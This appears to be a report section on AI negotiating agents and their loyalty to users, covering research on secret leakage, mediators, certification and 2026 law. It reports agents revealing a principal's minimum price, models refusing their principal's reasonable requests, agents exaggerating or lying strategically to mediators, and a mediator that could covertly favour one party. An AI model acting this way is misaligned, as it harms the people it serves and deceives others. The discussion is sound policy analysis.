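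An agent that isn't secretly working for someone else can still fail its user, because developers train language models to help whoever they are talking to, and in a negotiation that is the opponent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks $15,000 for her car but would accept $12,000. She tells her agent to keep her minimum and her eagerness secret. The agent tells the buyer her minimum, then agrees to $11,500 under pressure and adds that she seems motivated to sell.

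Li and Shi tested 13 models in situations like this. Nine harmed their principal in fewer than 20% of the tests. Three did so in more than half, mostly by refusing the principal's own reasonable requests, such as summarising her notes. Instructions and training that reduced leaks tended to increase these refusals.

Huang, Chen and colleagues are more hopeful in *Loyal Agents* (2026). They found that even GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget in a rental negotiation. They then trained small open-weight models against an AI opponent that tried to work out the user's secrets from each reply. In their 8-billion-parameter models, leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points, and the models became better at their tasks. These figures are for single replies, though, and an opponent in a long conversation can keep pressing. If the gains hold in long conversations, even people who can afford only a small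 model could have an agent that keeps their secrets.

A contract could also require loyalty to the user. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None included a duty of loyalty, and paying for a better version generally didn't add one. Greenwood suggests that companies building agents on these models should promise specific behaviour, such as staying within a spending limit and disclosing any commission that influences a recommendation. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept similar duties, because lawyers must keep their clients' information confidential. When Greenwood gave GPT-4o-mini a contract of this kind, it passed 33 of 40 consumer tests. It failed some of the others because it refused requests it had authority to carry out.

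A user can easily spot a purchase over the limit, but not a recommendation that is slightly worse than it should be. Independent testers could look for such recommendations by giving an agent the same task many times, with and without a commission, and comparing its choices.

### Warning people about a stronger agent

Kapoor and colleagues propose digital credentials that would list an agent's design, main capabilities and tools, and identify someone accountable for it. Deals would pass through clearinghouses that watch for fraud and manipulation. Users could also tell their agents to deal only with agents of the same capability level.

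A warning would have been useful in Project Deal, where people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Someone who knows the other agent is stronger can negotiate in person, give their own agent a fixed price, or go elsewhere. Going elsewhere is easy in a market with many sellers, but not for a small country that wants a treaty with a particular great power. The two countries could instead agree to use the same agent.

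Even if both sides had the same agent, the results could be very unequal. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Grok 4.7 bargain over a price, with each copy knowing the other's limit. In negotiations of up to six messages, the seller took 98.7% of the surplus on average when it made the first offer, and 17.4% when the buyer did. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 divided the surplus much more evenly. A matching rule would therefore have to specify who makes the first offer and what each side knows, as well as which agents they use.

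Certifying an agent's capability is also difficult because its results depend on its opponent. Suppose agent A gets 60% of the surplus against B, B gets 60% against C, and C gets 60% against A. Each averages 50%, so a rating based on averages would rank them equally, even though every match between them is unequal. This could happen in practice, since the leading models from different companies did not perform against one another as their general ability would suggest.

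A certifier could publish the result of every pairing instead, but 20 agents that can each buy or sell make 400 pairings, and each new version of one agent would require 39 more tests. Certifying a minimum standard would be easier. An agent might have to keep its principal's limit secret, never sign at a loss, and win at least 40% of the surplus against a fixed set of strong opponents. This would help people avoid the worst agents, though it would not make deals equal.

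A company could evade a matching rule by having an agent certified as weak send the messages while a stronger model decides what to offer. The messages might not reveal this, so inspectors would need access to the company's computers.

Making both sides reveal what a deal is worth to them, in the name of fairness, can reduce the total gains from trade. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price. When the agents knew everyone's exact values rather than just their ranking, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less. When Claude Opus 5.5 played every trader, the gains from trade fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%. But in more complicated exchanges, where two agents swapped ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models achieved larger total gains with exact values than with rankings.

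### Software that refuses a bad contract

A small program outside the AI model could compare every proposed contract with the principal's limit and block any that is worse than no deal. This would prevent the most costly mistakes of the weakest agents, and some mistakes by newer ones. In price negotiations run by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer 8.9% of the time when it had no information about the other side's value. The check is simple arithmetic, so it costs almost nothing to run, and a persuasive opponent can't change its result.

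Such a check would give the car seller only limited protection. A check set at $12,000 would block a sale at $11,500, but her agent has already revealed her minimum, so the buyer can offer $12,001 and the offer will pass. If the buyer would have paid $14,000, the seller gets $1 of a $2,000 surplus. She could set the check at $13,000, but she would lose any buyer willing to pay only $12,500.

A stronger party could also hide the loss in terms the program doesn't check, such as a later fee or a separate contract. In treaty talks, the program would need a value for every clause, which a government often can't supply. Some losses are also deliberate, as when a firm sells cheaply to win a new customer. Principals therefore need a way to override the check, which gives a persuasive opponent a reason to try to persuade them instead.

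### Giving the bargaining to a neutral system

An AI mediator could stop two unequal agents from bargaining directly. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a cautious version with people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. Some pairs had the help of a mediator that ran on GPT-4.1 and worked as follows:

1. The buyer and seller reached an agreement on their own.
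2. The AI read their agreement and messages, then privately interviewed each of them about what they wanted.
3. A second AI agent read both interviews and wrote a new proposal.
4. The proposal replaced the original agreement only if both people accepted it.

Settling the price first gives people less reason to hide information. A buyer who reveals an urgent deadline before agreeing on a price invites the seller to ask for more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can mention the deadline and reject any new terms that exploit it.

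Both people accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. Participants with the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal 5.64 out of 7, while those without it rated theirs 4.90. Yang and Nyarko caution that some of this difference may come from the attention participants received in the interview or from hearing the offer described as good for both sides. They also did not measure how much the new terms were worth.

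The mediator left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added practical terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. A weaker negotiator who had agreed to a bad price would therefore keep that price, but might get a more useful deal.

A mediator that proposed the main terms from the start could do more about an unfair split. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that tried to maximize the total gain, and it came close when it knew both sides' exact values. Agents that bargained directly in the same markets did better with less detailed information, so exact information may be more useful to a mediator than to an opponent. But the researchers gave their mediator the true values, and a real mediator would usually have to ask each side for them.

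The parties might then lie. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem already limits what a mediator can achieve by asking, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) offers some evidence on how AI agents would answer. It tested eight models that had a stake in how someone used their reports. By default, they exaggerated by a predictable amount, so anyone who knew a model's bias could subtract it. But a mediator that did this to everyone would penalize honest parties. If most sellers overstated their limit by 10, it might treat an honest seller's limit of 40 as 30.

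Other agents lie more strategically. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that reported their preferences to a central system, which paired them with partners. Under one set of rules, lying often got an agent a better partner, sometimes at another agent's expense, but under another set, many of the lies backfired. A party with a better agent would probably be better at telling when to lie, so even a neutral mediator could favour that party.

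Forethought hopes that designers can make lying to the mediator rarely worthwhile, or at least make it hard to tell when a lie would help. The second approach would work less well against a rich party that could simulate the mediator thousands of times to find out which lies succeed.

Whoever runs the mediator also learns both sides' limits and could quietly favour one of them. If a seller would accept 80 and a buyer would pay 100, both prefer a price of 95 to no deal, and neither can see that the mediator could have proposed 90. Auditors could run the same case twice with the parties' names swapped. If the price changed, the system would be favouring one of them based on their name.

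That test wouldn't reveal a more general bias, such as a preference for the style of argument that large foreign ministries use. If the delegates ran on the same model as the mediator, they might share the bias and advise both sides to accept its proposals. Parties could reduce this risk by using delegates from different developers and agreeing on a second mediator, built on another model, to hear appeals.

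### The law at the end of 2026

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two automated agents can already form a contract even if no person has reviewed it. The act also lets people undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. Greenwood notes that companies cannot override this rule by contract. The rule helps someone who mistakenly orders ten printers instead of one, but it doesn't clearly help someone whose own agent agreed to a bad price.

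It is less clear who must pay when an agent causes harm. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question as "wide open" in June. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported that some of the world's biggest banks were warning consumers to be careful with AI shopping assistants.

Platforms also have considerable power to keep their customers' agents out. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* explains that platforms can ban automated access in their terms of service, and can sometimes use a US anti-hacking law against agents that get around technical barriers. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about AI shopping agents, seems to be producing a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's. In March 2026, a court temporarily allowed Perplexity's agents on Amazon.

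Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that he wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. Senator Edward Markey introduced a narrower bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. As of July, no state legislature was known to have addressed AI agents specifically, according to *The Agentic Web*.

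Technical standards for establishing an agent's identity are further along than those for establishing its loyalty. Developers can extend the systems that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, so that an agent can prove who authorised it. That proof doesn't show that the agent is competent or serves only that person. Consumer Reports and Stanford University are working together on agents that are "loyal by design", but Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes certification only as a possibility.

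These rules and proposals concern consumers and businesses. Governments that want similar protections in treaty talks would have to negotiate them as part of the ground rules, and the stronger side could refuse.

### Compared with what weak parties have now

*The Agentic Web* accepts that people with weaker agents may lose to those with stronger ones, but questions whether this would be worse than existing inequalities. Today, a person dealing with a large platform can usually only accept its terms or leave.

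Suppose a company wrongly charges a customer $40, and disputing the charge would take two hours. Many customers would give up, but an agent could dispute it at almost no cost. If the company's stronger agent wins 60% of these disputes, the customer gets back $16 on average. If both agents were equally good, each side might win half the time, and the customer would get back $20 on average. Compared with that, having a weaker agent costs the customer $4, while having no agent and giving up costs $20. Agents could also find other customers with the same complaint and help them act together.

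This works only if companies give customers' agents access, and agents may also bring new disadvantages. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", in which sellers use personal data to charge each customer a different price. Stocker and Lehr expect that agents may replace some market prices with individual bargaining. A shop's price tag protects people who haggle badly, because they pay the same as everyone else. If agents negotiated every purchase, these people could pay more than they do today.

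A small country that buys AI services on a company's standard terms is in much the same position as the platform's customer, and even a mediocre agent might get it a better contract. In treaty talks, the country already has diplomats and allies, so a mediocre agent would add less and could do harm by revealing the country's negotiating limits.
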